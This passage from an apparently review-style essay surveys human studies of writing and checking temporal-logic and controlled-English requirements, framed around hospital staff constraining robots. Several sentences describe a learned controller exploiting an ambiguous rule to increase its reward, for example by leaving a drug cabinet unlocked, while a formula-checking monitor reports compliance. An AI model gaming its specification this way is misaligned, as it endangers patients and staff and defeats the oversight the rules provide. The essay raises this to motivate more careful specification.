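FRETISH gives these words a fixed logical meaning, which removes the ambiguity for the computer but not necessarily for the reader. "If" and "when" both state a one-way condition, and without a timing word the response has to come eventually. The survey's closest equivalent is "only sufficient" combined with "at some indefinite point after". That combination was the most popular reading for only one of the six sentences with "if" or "when", and tied for first on another. An untrained reader of FRETISH is therefore likely to misread a default, which is a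 good reason to write out the timing every time.

Of the three keywords, "while" is the least likely to be misread about timing, so writers who use the state-driven EARS template can have some confidence that readers will apply the rule throughout the state. The rule "While a person is near, the robot shall stand still" also avoids the problem with the ward arm, which could stop once and then move again.

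### Five template systems compared

The widest comparison of templates on text is by Großer, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking requirement template systems*. It extends an earlier conference paper, *A Comparative Evaluation of Requirement Template Systems* (2023), and covers five systems:

- EARS.
- Adv-EARS, an extended version of EARS.
- Boilerplates, a stock of sentence patterns with many variants.
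- MASTeR, a German system that distinguishes what a system does by itself from what it enables a user to do.
- SPIDER, which builds structured English sentences from property specification patterns so that software can translate them into temporal logic.

The researchers compared a control group of free-text requirements with versions rewritten in each system, for a total of 1,764 requirements. They scored the texts on seven quality characteristics, including completeness. Darif and colleagues describe the scoring as a set of 39 rules that the researchers derived from six standards and guidelines for writing individual requirements.

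Of the five systems, all but SPIDER had positive effects on all seven characteristics. MASTeR and Boilerplates, which offer the most variants, did best on completeness, and MASTeR did best overall. But most effect sizes were similar, and Großer and colleagues concluded that there was no clear favourite. A team choosing between EARS and MASTeR can reasonably decide on other grounds, such as which one its members already know.

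SPIDER's low score is interesting because SPIDER is the closest of the five to FRETISH. A sentence that has to match a temporal pattern may become stiff or lose detail that the pattern has no place for, and rules written for ordinary requirements would penalise both. If that explains the score, SPIDER could still have the most exact meaning of the five, because the scores measure how well a sentence follows good writing practice, not how exact its meaning is.

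Text metrics take little effort to run and are repeatable. They can detect a missing actor, a vague adverb, a pronoun or two requirements in one sentence, and they apply the same standard to thousands of sentences. But they make templates look better than they should, for two reasons. First, if a rule checks that a requirement names the responsible system, a template with a compulsory slot for the system passes automatically. Second, someone who rewrites a requirement in a template also rereads it closely, so part of the improvement may come from the attention. To separate the effect of the template from the effect of the attention, a study would need another group of requirements, rewritten with equal care in free text.

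A larger problem is that readers can interpret a sentence differently even when it follows every rule. "When event A occurs, the system shall perform B" has an actor, an active verb and no vague words, but the survey gives good reason to expect disagreement about its meaning. Statistical measures of text can also miss ambiguity. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* reports perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, for clear requirements and ambiguous variants of them. Ambiguity raised perplexity by 17.8% on average in one part of the benchmark, but by under 5% in the other two. Ambiguous words and structures contributed most of the increase. Vague or semantically ambiguous sentences contributed less, so perplexity does little to distinguish a vague requirement from a clear one.

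Winter, Femmer and Vogelsang (2020), in *How do Quantifiers Affect the Quality of Requirements?*, showed readers sentences alongside three pictures and asked which pictures matched. One sentence was about a machine with "no less than 5 defects". According to the summary by Fischbach and colleagues, readers found negative phrasings like this more ambiguous than affirmative ones like "at least 5". An EARS slot accepts either phrasing, so the template does not remove this source of ambiguity.

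Großer and colleagues also tested the templates with 43 participants, mostly students, who read and wrote requirements in EARS and MASTeR. They concluded that templates need substantial prior training, and that understanding or writing requirements at all takes deep domain knowledge and experience. This casts doubt on the idea that people can pick up EARS with little training. For lay authors, it is the most important finding from this comparison, because the favourable text scores are for requirements that someone has already put into a template correctly. Ward staff would have the domain knowledge that most students lack, but would not have been trained in the templates.

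### How often real requirements are ambiguous, and whether it does harm

*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes an automatic system that formalised each of 64 requirements for a haemodialysis machine five times. A solver then checked whether the five formulas for each requirement were equivalent. For 12 requirements (18.8%, with a confidence interval of 11% to 30%), the formulas differed in meaning. In one case, two neighbouring rules set limits for blood flow of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", which leaves it unclear which rule applies at exactly 200. EARS would accept both ranges, but a language that requires $<$ or $\le$ would make the author state whether each range includes 200.

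The 18.8% figure measures how often one automatic system interpreted the same requirement inconsistently, and people may disagree about different requirements. If the system always reads "when" in the same way, a sentence that divides practitioners evenly counts as unambiguous. By the standard of the conditionals survey, nearly all of the sentences tested were ambiguous. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, a round of clarification guided by the solver reduced the 12 ambiguous requirements to none. Afterwards the five formulas matched every time, but they could all express a reading that the requirement's author didn't intend.

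Ambiguity is only worth removing if it causes trouble later, and researchers have rarely tested whether it does. In *Applying bayesian data analysis for causal inference about requirements quality*, Frattini, Fucci and colleagues (2025) gave 19 practitioners from six companies and six students four one-sentence requirements each, and asked them to draw the things mentioned and the links between them. The requirements came from the specification of a facility that processes data from a Mars probe. One had no deliberate defect, one was in the passive voice, one had an ambiguous pronoun and one had both defects. In the pronoun sentence, a processing unit stores data for scientific evaluation and "it" must comply with certain principles. "It" could mean the unit, the data or the evaluation.

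Frattini and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the drawings and used it to simulate how each defect compared with the clean sentence. The ambiguous pronoun led to more wrong links in 44.6% of the comparisons and fewer in 5.2%. The passive voice led to more in 11.5% and fewer in 10.5%, which is practically no difference, but it did make people omit links somewhat more often. The researchers conclude that organisations should look for ambiguous pronouns and needn't devote special effort to the passive.

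The evidence for a contrast between the two defects is weaker than it looks from the numbers, because each defect appeared in just one sentence. The pronoun sentence may have been harder for some other reason, and these data can't rule that out. An earlier experiment by Kamsties and colleagues, which Frattini and colleagues describe, supports the finding about pronouns. Students who translated requirements into a more formal notation resolved between 20% and 37% of the ambiguous pronouns wrongly. Their errors would have passed into the formal version without any sign that the original was unclear.

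These results are unfavorable to EARS in particular. Its fixed order puts the system's name before "shall", which discourages the passive, but the passive seems to do little harm. Pronouns seem to do more harm, and EARS still allows them in its free slots. FRETISH excludes both passives and pronouns.

Frattini and colleagues summarise the few studies of ambiguity in whole projects as agreeing that its effect on later work is negligible. A likely reason is that discussions and inspections resolve many doubts before anyone builds the wrong thing. They work less well when nobody notices the ambiguity. Berry (2007), in *Requirements Engineering*, describes writers who are unaware that their phrase has a second reading. Ribeiro, in *The Prevalence and Impact of Persistent Ambiguity in Software Requirements Specification Documents*, argues that readers often settle on one reading unconsciously,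 so repeated inspections miss the problem. In the three projects that Ribeiro's thesis examined, the teams missed some ambiguities, but their way of working still prevented damage.

Training a policy removes some of that protection. A programmer who implements "the drug cabinet shall unlock" will probably keep the cabinet locked the rest of the time without being told, because drug cabinets are meant to restrict access. A reinforcement-learning controller has only the formula and the reward, and will exploit whatever the sentence left open if doing so increases the reward. The reassuring results from software projects therefore probably understate the harm an ambiguous constraint can cause in a learned controller. No experiment described here has measured that harm.

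## Experiments on writing requirements

A ward manager who wants to constrain a robot has to turn something she knows about the ward into a sentence or formula with the same meaning. Surveys of readers don't test this skill, because they start from existing sentences. Six studies bear on how well people do it. Nearly all the participants were students or engineers, and none wrote FRETISH, so the evidence comes from related notations, namely raw temporal logic, property specification patterns and EARS.

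### Writing raw temporal logic

There would be less need for notations easier than LTL if people could write LTL correctly after a few lectures. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began to doubt that people could do this when two of them attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker's short introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

The study ran for two years in four rounds. In the first, 90 students in a logic course at a US university wrote translation exercises for one another, which gave the researchers questions that people had got wrong. They put the most productive ones to 57 students from the next year's course, who had attended four lectures and completed a lab session and two assignments, far more training than a hospital would give its porters. The third round tested 29 researchers who had encountered LTL before,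 22 of whom worked in formal methods, and in the fourth, 11 students explained their reasoning aloud. The questions were about a panel with red, green and blue lights or, in the last round, a robotic locomotive with an engine, a door and a headlight.

Error rates were about twice as high for writing LTL as for reading it. When translating English into LTL, the 57 students got 47% of their answers wrong, the researchers 28% and the 11 students 47%. When translating LTL into English, they got 23%, 15% and 24% wrong. The reading error rates may slightly understate misunderstanding, because someone who translates a formula as "red is on until green is on" has copied its words and may still misunderstand it.

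The most common mistake in writing requirements concerned "always". In the second round, 47 of the 285 answers misplaced or omitted it, and most of these omitted it. For example, the rule "whenever a person is near, the robot stands still" should be written $G(near \to still)$. Without the $G$, $near \to still$ constrains only the first moment of the run. If nobody is near when the robot starts up, the formula is true even if the robot later moves while people are near. The missing "always" can also be an inner one. "Once the alarm sounds, the arm stays stopped" needs $G(alarm \to G\,stopped)$. Without the inner $G$, $G(alarm \to stopped)$ allows the arm to start again as soon as the alarm stops.

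Leaving out "always" is an understandable mistake, because English requirements leave it implied. "The robot shall give way to patients" means every time. FRETISH adds "always" to triggers by default, but its default timing is "eventually", so "Robot shall satisfy slow" is true of a robot that is slow once. Someone who tends to leave out "always" could make much the same mistake in FRETISH.

Some students also assumed that nothing changes unless the change is stated in the formula, so a light that comes on stays on. A reader who makes the same assumption would take "the robot shall stop" to mean that the robot will stay stopped.

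The researchers' mistakes could be subtle. One question asked for a formula stating that the red light is on in exactly one state. A wrong answer from this group was $F(red \land X\,G\,\neg red)$, which means that red is on at some point and off in every later state. This formula also allows red to be on in earlier states. The writer was apparently thinking of the first time red comes on, but $F$ ("eventually") can refer to any time. Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

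When reading, participants had the most trouble with "until". Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 in the last round thought "red until blue" did not require blue to ever come on, which suggests that FRETISH's weaker "until" suits untrained users better than LTL's. Other participants thought red had to go off when blue came on. Under that reading, a robot told to stay still until the path is clear would have to move once it cleared.

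The finding most relevant to controlled languages is that some students misused the English keyword "after". The students in the second round used Electrum, a notation that replaces LTL's single letters with English words. Electrum uses "after" for the "next" operator, so "after red" means that red is on in the next state. Some students instead put "after" between two clauses, as English speakers do. Electrum silently inserted an "and" between adjacent terms, so it accepted these formulas but gave them a meaning the students hadn't intended. Greenman and colleagues recommended "next_state" as the keyword, and the following year's course adopted it, apparently with better results. The maintainers of Alloy, the modelling language that Electrum extends, also agreed to restrict the silent "and" so that such formulas would produce an error. An English keyword helps only if its grammar and meaning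 are close to those of ordinary English. Otherwise an unfamiliar symbol may be safer, because readers won't assume they already know what it means.

Eighteen of the answers listed as errors in the second round were correct under a different but reasonable reading of the English. For example, "Blue will turn on" could mean that blue is on now or later, or that it must change from off to on. The researchers reworded some questions for the third round, which had only one such answer.

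Participants had no tool to show them what their formulas meant, which probably raised the error rates, but the formulas were short and the lights needed no interpretation.

### Which way the errors go

A wrong formula can forbid too much or too little. In *Right or Wrong*, Jovanovic and Sullivan (2024) examined this using more than 97,000 submissions that master's students at two Portuguese universities made to a teaching website for Alloy between 2019 and 2023. Each exercise gave a property in English, and the site compared the student's formula with a hidden correct one. If the formulas differed in meaning, the site showed a situation that only one of them allowed, and the student could try again.

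Of the 6,269 submissions that used temporal operators, 24% were correct and 19% contained errors that stopped them from running at all. The rest ran but had the wrong meaning:

| Fault in the temporal formula | Share of submissions |
|---|---|
| Allows something it should forbid | 16% |
| Forbids something it should allow | 12% |
| Does both | 29% |

Jovanovic and Sullivan conclude that temporal operators lead novices to write properties that are often too permissive. Being too permissive was the only error in about 7% of simple relational formulas and in more than twice that share of temporal ones. The tendency is modest, though, because formulas whose only error was being too strict were nearly as common. The more important result for safety is that nearly four in five of the temporal formulas that ran but were wrong allowed at least some behaviour that the English ruled out. These are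 shares of submissions, so a student who submitted the same mistake ten times is counted ten times.

One example shows the familiar mistake of leaving out "always". The exercise was to state, in a model of a computer's trash can, that a protected file is never sent to the trash. The faulty formula said that no file is both protected and in the trash. Without "always", the software checked this only in the first state, so the formula allowed a protected file to go into the trash one step later.

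People tend to notice a rule that is too strict sooner than one that is too permissive. If a rule is too strict, a delivery robot stays out of a corridor it should use, and the staff complain the same morning. If the rule is too permissive, a monitor that checks the formula reports full compliance while the robot does what the rule's author wanted to forbid. A controller in training may also exploit the gap, as did the controller that left the drug cabinet unlocked. Rules that are too strict can also cause harm, because staff who find them obstructive may have them switched off.

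A single automatic edit, such as inserting or replacing one operator, would have corrected about a fifth of the faulty temporal submissions. When the edit inserted a temporal operator, that operator was "always" in almost every case. Students also tended to make the same mistakes. Across all the kinds of logic on the site, only about 10% of the purely permissive formulas differed in meaning from the others. A tool for authors could check for these few mistakes and, for instance, prompt the author to confirm that a rule should apply only at the start.

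With feedback, students often reached a correct formula. On the two sets of temporal exercises, 81% and 61% of attempts included a correct formula, though only 41% and 23% began with one. But the site needed a correct answer written in advance to produce its counterexamples, and an author with a new safety rule has no such answer.

### Patterns against logic

Patterns should prevent many of these errors, because the writer chooses a ready-made phrase and the catalogue supplies the operators. Czepa and colleagues tested this in the largest controlled experiment on writing described here. They randomly assigned 215 computer science students at the University of Vienna to one of three languages:

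- LTL.
- Property specification patterns, which the students wrote as phrases such as "a precedes b", with a scope where they needed one.
- An event processing language (EPL), in which the writer gives a rule a starting verdict and then lists sequences of events that change it. "No surgery before screening" would start as satisfied and become permanently violated if surgery occurred first.

The students received a document about their language a week in advance, could bring it and their notes, and could earn up to 10% of their course marks. They had 90 minutes to formalise, on paper, five sets of rules from lending, hospital treatment and building renovation. In the set on stomach surgery, a screening had to come before any operation, the surgeons could use keyhole or open surgery but not both, and a period of nursing had to follow. Each task listed the events and activities to use, so the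 students didn't have to choose the atomic propositions.

Three experts graded each answer separately for form (whether it obeyed the language's grammar) and for meaning. The table gives mean grades, mean times, and the share of answers that their writers agreed were correct. People with at least a year of work experience also appear in the rows for their courses.

| Participants | Language | Number | Form | Meaning | Minutes | Writer thought it correct |
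|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | LTL | 49 | 57% | 28% | 43 | 35% |
| Bachelor's | Patterns | 47 | 69% | 50% | 49 | 37% |
| Bachelor's | EPL | 49 | 62% | 38% | 45 | 35% |
| Master's | LTL | 21 | 57% | 31% | 52 | 46% |
| Master's | Patterns | 17 | 65% | 47% | 56 | 51% |
| Master's | EPL | 24 | 72% | 50% | 59 | 44% |
| Work experience | LTL | 20 | 59% | 31% | 49 | 38% |
| Work experience | Patterns | 17 | 67% | 49% | 49 | 34% |
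| Work experience | EPL | 22 | 66% | 44% | 49 | 42% |

Among bachelor's students, patterns were clearly the best language for getting the meaning right. A randomly chosen pattern writer had a higher mark than a randomly chosen LTL writer about 84% of the time. Patterns also did better than LTL among master's students and people with work experience, but in those groups EPL did about as well as patterns. This may be because EPL is more like programming, which more advanced students are used to, since the writer thinks through what happens event by event. None of the differences in time was statistically significant.

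The researchers excluded eight people, five of them from the pattern group. Three of those five had written in some other notation, such as activity diagrams. Leaving them out is reasonable, but it may make patterns look slightly better than they are, because some people evidently didn't manage to use patterns at all.

The students' confidence did not reliably match their results. Bachelor's students who used patterns earned nearly twice as many marks for meaning as those who used LTL, but they thought their answers were correct only slightly more often. Master's students were more confident than bachelor's students in every language, even in patterns, where their marks were a little lower. Among people with work experience, the LTL writers were more confident than the pattern writers but had far lower marks. A project therefore can't rely on authors to flag the rules they got wrong.

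Students did better with patterns than with raw LTL, so a team choosing between the two should choose patterns. But even with patterns, students lost about half of the marks for meaning. The best score in the experiment was 81%, so none of the 207 students captured the full meaning of all five sets of rules. Partial marks also make the results look more useful than they are. A formalisation of the surgery rules that includes the screening and nursing rules but omits "not both" might earn most of the marks, yet a scheduling agent trained on it could book a patient for two operations.

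The students worked on paper, without a parser to reject sentences that broke the grammar. A parser would have forced them to fix their errors of form, and perhaps to think again, but it couldn't have detected a well-formed rule with the wrong meaning. In every row of the table, the mark for meaning is well below the mark for form.

Lay authors such as ward staff might do better than the Vienna students because they know their own rules, whereas the students were formalising other people's. But they might do worse, because the students had studied computing, had a week to prepare and were given ready-made propositions. Most of the students weren't native speakers of English, and the researchers suspect that native speakers would have done better.

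### Choosing the wrong pattern

In spring 2003, researchers compared the online catalogue by Dwyer and colleagues with Prospec, a tool that uses questions and diagrams to lead a writer to a pattern and a scope. The participants were students, researchers and instructors from three computer science departments. After a 30-minute tutorial, each person specified five English properties with one tool and five with the other. *Supporting Documentation for the 2003 SPS-Prospec Experiment*, by Mondragon and Salamah, reports their choices. Its tables combine the answers from both tools, so they show which properties people had trouble specifying, but not whether Prospec's guidance helped.

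One sentence was "A list shall remove all its elements before it can be deleted". Nobody chose the right answer. Fifteen people chose precedence over the whole run, no doubt because of the word "before". Precedence requires only that the list has been empty at some time before the deletion, so someone could refill the list and delete it without emptying it again.

The hospital also has rules of this form, such as "The robot shall close its lid before it moves". If an engineer formalises this as "closing the lid precedes moving", the robot permanently satisfies the rule the first time it closes its lid. It can then open the lid and drive off with the drugs exposed. The rule needs absence with a different scope, so that once the lid opens, the robot never moves until the lid closes. Another sentence in the experiment, about a process that must release its locks before it terminates, had the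 same structure, and again nobody got it right.

Under another rule, from the time a train applies maximum braking to the time it stops, it must not enter a closed gate and must keep a safe distance from the train in front. Fourteen people chose the scope "between braking and stopping", and only three chose "after braking until stopping". The English wording seems to suggest "between", but a "between" rule does not apply if its closing event never occurs, as with the alarm that nobody resets. The rule would therefore not apply to a train whose brakes fail, which is the case it most needs to cover.

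Errors were concentrated in the sentences that needed "after … until". Each sentence drew roughly 30 answers. Between 11 and 14 people chose the right combination for each of the three sentences whose rule applied over the whole run, but no more than three did for any of the six that needed "after … until". Mondragon and Salamah determined the right answers themselves, by careful reading and with test traces, and some participants may have understood the English differently. Even so, scope looks like the hardest part of writing with patterns.

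Writers can often avoid the problem by describing a state instead of an order of events. "While its lid is open, the robot shall stand still" covers every opening of the lid without a scope that has a separate start and end. The experiment didn't test such rewording, but its results are a good reason to try it.

### A test with students from many fields

In *Temporal Patterns for Document Verification*, Jakšić and Freitag recruited 108 volunteers from various fields of study. These were the participants closest to lay authors, and none had experience with the notations tested. They wrote rules about the order of material in a web document, such as a rule that every definition must be followed by an example. Half of them used computation tree logic (CTL), a relative of LTL that distinguishes what happens on every possible path from what happens on some path. The other half used 45 patterns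 that the researchers had adapted from the catalogue by Dwyer and colleagues.

The CTL group had about 45 minutes of training and the pattern group about 30. Both then formalised the same five rules for a digital camera's manual. The pattern group got just over 70% of them right. The paper's text reports about 32% for the CTL group, but its table of scores works out to 38%. Eighteen of the 54 people in the pattern group got all five rules right, and nobody in the CTL group did.

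Patterns did not help everyone, however. Six people in the pattern group got nothing right, compared with two in the CTL group, and no pattern user got exactly one rule right. Perhaps most people understood the patterns and used them fairly well, while about one in nine never understood them. If this also happens among ward staff, an organisation would need to identify those who don't understand the patterns before it puts their rules into a robot.

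The 70% is not directly comparable with Vienna's 50%, because the training included examples similar in structure to the test questions and the scoring was more lenient in one respect. Jakšić and Freitag accepted rules that were stricter than required and rejected only those that were too weak. This scoring is sensible for safety, since it counts the errors that permit unsafe behaviour, but it would also accept a rule that forbids a robot to move at all.

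Half an hour of training can be enough for people without a background in logic to write short temporal rules that are usable most of the time. This is the most encouraging result for lay authors among the six studies, but the participants were university students, and the rules were about a camera manual, which is static. Every unit of a document also comes with labels such as "definition" or "example", whereas a condition such as "a person is near" depends on a detector.

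### Ten people writing EARS

EARS requirements have no exact meaning that graders can compare answers with, so the experiment by Ebrahimi Salari and colleagues is much less exact than the studies of LTL and patterns. Its ten participants were four experienced engineers at an automation company and six researchers and managers. After a tutorial of about ten minutes, they rewrote three one-sentence requirements in EARS. These covered unique user accounts, malware warnings, and allowing only authorised devices to connect to an industrial network.

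All ten participants managed to use the templates, and the researchers conclude that people write such requirements easily. But the participants didn't always choose the same template. Everyone used the ubiquitous template for the user accounts. For the malware warning, five people used the event-driven template and five used the one for unwanted behaviour, with one person using both. For the device rule, the participants used four of the five templates between them. Some of this variation is harmless because "when" and "if" have the same logical form in EARS.

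Incompleteness was the most common problem, and participants found it mostly in the sentences they had received. One participant asked what happens if the device is not authorised, and pointed out that the requirement did not cover failures, start-up or a safe default state. This supports the use of templates, because a slot for a trigger makes the writer identify the trigger. A good engineer then asks what should happen without it, though a less experienced writer may not.

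The experiment did not score correctness, so it can't show how often the rewritten sentences kept their meaning. The published examples suggest that meaning can easily be lost. The original rule about devices was "Only authorized devices are allowed to connect to the ICS network", where ICS stands for industrial control system. The EARS version that the researchers used to build their software tests was, in essence, "When the device is authorised, the system shall grant access to the device". This version drops the word "only", which kept unauthorised devices out. The "if and only if" in the definition of EARS still excludes them, but a reader who takes the trigger as merely sufficient would accept a system that admits every device. The researchers' tests included an unauthorised device, so they evidently kept the original intention in mind.

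With ten participants, three requirements and no control group, the study can't support general conclusions about EARS. Its results fit poorly with those of Großer and colleagues, who concluded from a study of 43 participants that templates need substantial training. Experience may explain part of the difference, because most of those 43 were students. The difference may also arise because a sentence's form is much easier to get right than its content, as the Vienna marks for form and meaning suggest.

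### Lay authors and free English

None of the six studies asked lay people to write constraints for a robot, a reinforcement-learning controller or a language-model agent. The last round of the LTL study came closest, but its locomotive was only the setting for exam-style questions, answered by people who had taken a course in logic. Applying any of these error rates to nurses who write rules for a learned policy therefore means extrapolating from students to lay people and from abstract events to a trained system's behaviour.

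The studies also have no control group that wrote in free English. They compare one formal notation with another or, for EARS, make no comparison. The results show that patterns are easier to write correctly than temporal logic, but not whether a ward manager does better with patterns than by writing an ordinary paragraph and answering an engineer's questions about it, which is what most organisations would otherwise do.

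One related experiment did include plain English, but it tested understanding rather than writing. In this earlier study, described by Czepa and colleagues, 190 participants worked with rules about software architecture in English or in one of two structured languages, one of them built on property specification patterns. The study found no difference in how well people understood the rules. The researchers suggest that the structured languages may be nearly as readable as English, or that the ambiguity of English may cancel out its familiarity. The rules used only a few patterns, and participants may have recognised some of them from well-known architectures.

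A direct test would randomly assign ward staff to write requirements in free English, EARS or FRETISH, with the same time for training and questions in each group. It would also need a record of what each writer meant that doesn't depend on the written requirement. For example, researchers could show each writer short recordings of a robot before any writing begins and ask which ones should count as violations. They could then check the finished requirements, and later the trained robot, against those answers.

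## Experiments on reading and checking specifications

A ward manager may never write a constraint herself, because an engineer can interview her and write it, or a language model can draft it from her notes. She still has to confirm that the result is what she wanted, because nobody else knows. Engineers call this validation. Verification is checking that a system meets its specification, whether or not the specification is any good. Computers can do much of the verification, but not the validation. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) cites the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's view that nearly all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements rather than errors in implementing them. If she is right, safety depends heavily on how well people can read a specification and spot what is wrong with it.

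### Does this specification guarantee a win?

The most discouraging evidence comes from *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), a study from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. It tested a common claim in robotics, that people can understand what a system will do if a logical formula describes its behaviour. Participants read signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL for measured quantities and explicit time intervals. For example, $G_{[0,30]}(d > 1)$ means that the distance $d$ stays above 1 at every step from 0 to 30, and $F_{[0,30]}$ means "at some step from 0 to 30".

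The 62 participants came from a volunteer pool open to the general public and from research groups in formal methods. In each case they saw the map of a capture-the-flag game on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without being caught by the red players, who never moved. Next to the map was an STL specification of the plans that the blue team could follow. Participants chose one of three answers:

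- Valid: every plan that satisfies the specification wins.
- Invalid, because no plan can satisfy the specification.
- Invalid, because some plan that satisfies the specification loses.

After a tutorial with practice questions, each person judged a random 30 of the 60 cases and earned more money for more correct answers.

A made-up example shows why specifications are hard to check. A robot starts at home with the specification $F_{[0,20]}\,flag \land F_{[0,40]}\,home$, which requires it to be at the flag at some point within 20 steps and at home at some point within 40, in either order. Because the robot is at home at step 0, it meets the second requirement immediately. It can then walk to the flag and stay there for the rest of the game, so the specification allows a loss. A reader who assumes the robot must fetch the flag and return, and checks only that this plan wins, will answer "valid".

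The mean score was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would average 33%, but answering "valid" every time would average 50%, because half of the 60 specifications were valid.

Participants tended to approve specifications, so they were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about ones that allowed a loss. Both effects were statistically significant and large. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

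This approval bias matters for safety because it lets faulty rules through. Suppose a reviewer approves 80% of sound rules and 60% of faulty ones, and half of the rules she receives are faulty. Then 43% of the rules she approves are faulty, only slightly lower than the 50% among the rules she received. The project can still report that a stakeholder checked every rule.

The scoring may have exaggerated the bias. Participants who recognised that a specification was faulty but misidentified the kind of fault got no credit, whereas for a valid specification they only had to say that it was valid. There are some signs of the same bias in other studies, though. Siu and colleagues reanalysed answers that Greenman and colleagues had collected on whether a given trace satisfies an LTL formula. Those participants had studied LTL and did well overall, but in one of the three rounds they were not significantly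 more often right than wrong about traces that violated the formula. Siu and colleagues also cite older experiments that found a similar bias in people who checked specifications in Z, a formal notation for software.

Participants were more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so their confidence was almost no guide to whether they were right. Familiarity with formal methods correlated weakly with higher scores (0.28), and the scores of the familiar participants varied a lot. The 13 people who rated themselves most familiar were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Having a logician review the ward's rules would therefore probably help somewhat, but the logician's certainty shouldn't reassure anybody. Siu and colleagues point out that such experts mostly construct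 specifications and rarely practise breaking them, and suggest that training in auditing or quality assurance might be more useful.

### Formula, English text and decision tree

The researchers showed each specification as a raw formula, as structured text and as a decision tree of its propositions. The text format replaced the symbols with English words, put each proposition on its own line and indented the nested parts. Machine-learning researchers often describe decision trees as inherently readable.

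Participants tended to prefer the text, and several said it helped to have the symbols' meaning spelt out, but the format had no significant effect on their accuracy. The 62 participants gave 30 answers each, or about 600 per format if the formats were evenly spread. That many answers would probably have revealed a large advantage for the text, but might not have revealed a modest one.

This is good evidence that replacing logical symbols with English words isn't enough. It is weaker evidence against controlled languages, because the text was a symbol-by-symbol rendering, not a language designed for readers. Rendered the same way, the made-up specification would read something like "at some step from 0 to 20, the robot is at the flag, and at some step from 0 to 40, the robot is at home", and the loophole would be no easier to see. An author using property specification patterns would more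 likely have chosen a response pattern, "after reaching the flag, the robot returns home within 20 steps", which specifies the order. But that sentence has a different formula, so the improvement comes from guiding the author to a different formula, not from helping the reader understand the original one. A reader given the faulty formula in the best controlled English would still have to notice that the robot starts at home.

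The task also combined reading with planning. Participants had to understand the specification and then search the map for a plan that obeyed it but lost, so someone could understand every word and still fail at the search. The results can't show which step participants failed at, because no group read ordinary English rules and no group only had to explain what a specification meant. My best guess is the search, since neither the format nor the length or nesting of the specifications had a significant effect.

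If so, the easier wording of a controlled language would do little for reviewers, because their difficulty lies in imagining what could go wrong.

Siu told MIT News that formal methods might make systems interpretable "in some restricted and abstract sense", but not for practical validation. The experiment supports this for its demanding task, but leaves open whether people can understand a short rule in well-chosen English. Halili, Spoletini and Grubb (2025) explore an alternative to fixed renderings in *Augmenting, Not Replacing*. They had students interpret LTL formulas with and without a language model's explanations, then revised the model's prompt based on what they learned in the classroom.

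### Asking readers to draw examples

In a follow-up, Hurley and colleagues at the same laboratory tested whether people would do better if they had to work through examples. They used a simpler game, in which the blue player had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications, answering only "valid" or "invalid". The specifications were longer than those used in 2023.

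Two of the three groups had to draw paths on the map before they answered. To call a specification valid, they had to draw three paths that satisfied it and won. To call it invalid, they had to draw one that satisfied it and lost. For one of these groups, software checked every path and rejected any that broke the specification.

| Group | Mean accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
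| Drawing, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. All three groups scored above the 50% expected from guessing, but Hurley and colleagues consider such scores unacceptable for most real uses. The figures exclude eight people who had evidently given up.

The drawings suggest why the exercise helped so little. In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths did not satisfy the specification they were supposed to illustrate. But understanding the constraints wasn't enough. When a specification was faulty, the people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn paths that satisfied it. Those paths were valid examples of success, but they could not rule out a failure somewhere else. Some people who correctly rejected a faulty specification did so because of a losing path that the specification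 didn't actually allow.

One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and asking whether the specification would prevent it. A ward manager could check a rule the same way, by asking what the most reckless robot could do without breaking the rule. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases but haven't tested whether the training works.

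The approval bias did not reappear in this experiment, as participants were not significantly more accurate on valid specifications than on invalid ones. Familiarity with formal methods made no significant difference. The bias may have been absent partly because there were only two possible answers, so nobody could lose credit for choosing the wrong kind of fault. The low accuracy is therefore better established than the bias.

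### Claims of readability that few researchers test

Siu and colleagues also checked how other researchers had supported the claim that temporal logic is readable. They searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that described it as interpretable, explainable or transparent, and found 25. Three cited social science research in support, but none of the 25 built that research into its method, and in none did anyone other than the authors interpret a specification. Many of these claims concern software that infers a formula from recorded behaviour and offers it as an explanation. One such formula, which Siu and colleagues quote, includes the clause $G_{[470,491]}(z < 1.69)$. This clause is easy to translate into English, but the translation doesn't explain why the interval starts at step 470.

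Members of the same laboratory later surveyed research on explainable AI as a whole in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025). They found 18,254 papers, of which 253 had terms for human evaluation in their titles or abstracts. Only 128 of these, or 0.7% of the total, reported a study with people. The true share must be higher, because the search missed papers that tested people but didn't use the expected terms in their abstracts. An earlier survey that Suh and colleagues cite examined 300 papers from leading conferences and found that only one in five included an evaluation with users.

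Suh and colleagues add that papers without human tests often assume an explanation is clear because it is short or in natural language. Designers of controlled languages can easily make the same assumption. Many seem to, since most of the approaches Darif and colleagues reviewed had no validation beyond worked examples.

### Experiments that favour structured language

Researchers at the University of Vienna obtained more encouraging results in two controlled experiments with 216 participants in total. *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties* (Czepa and Zdun, 2020) compares LTL, property specification patterns and the event processing language EPL. Patterns were the easiest to understand and LTL was the hardest, with statistically significant differences in both experiments. Patterns also did better than LTL in the 215-participant writing experiment by Czepa and colleagues.

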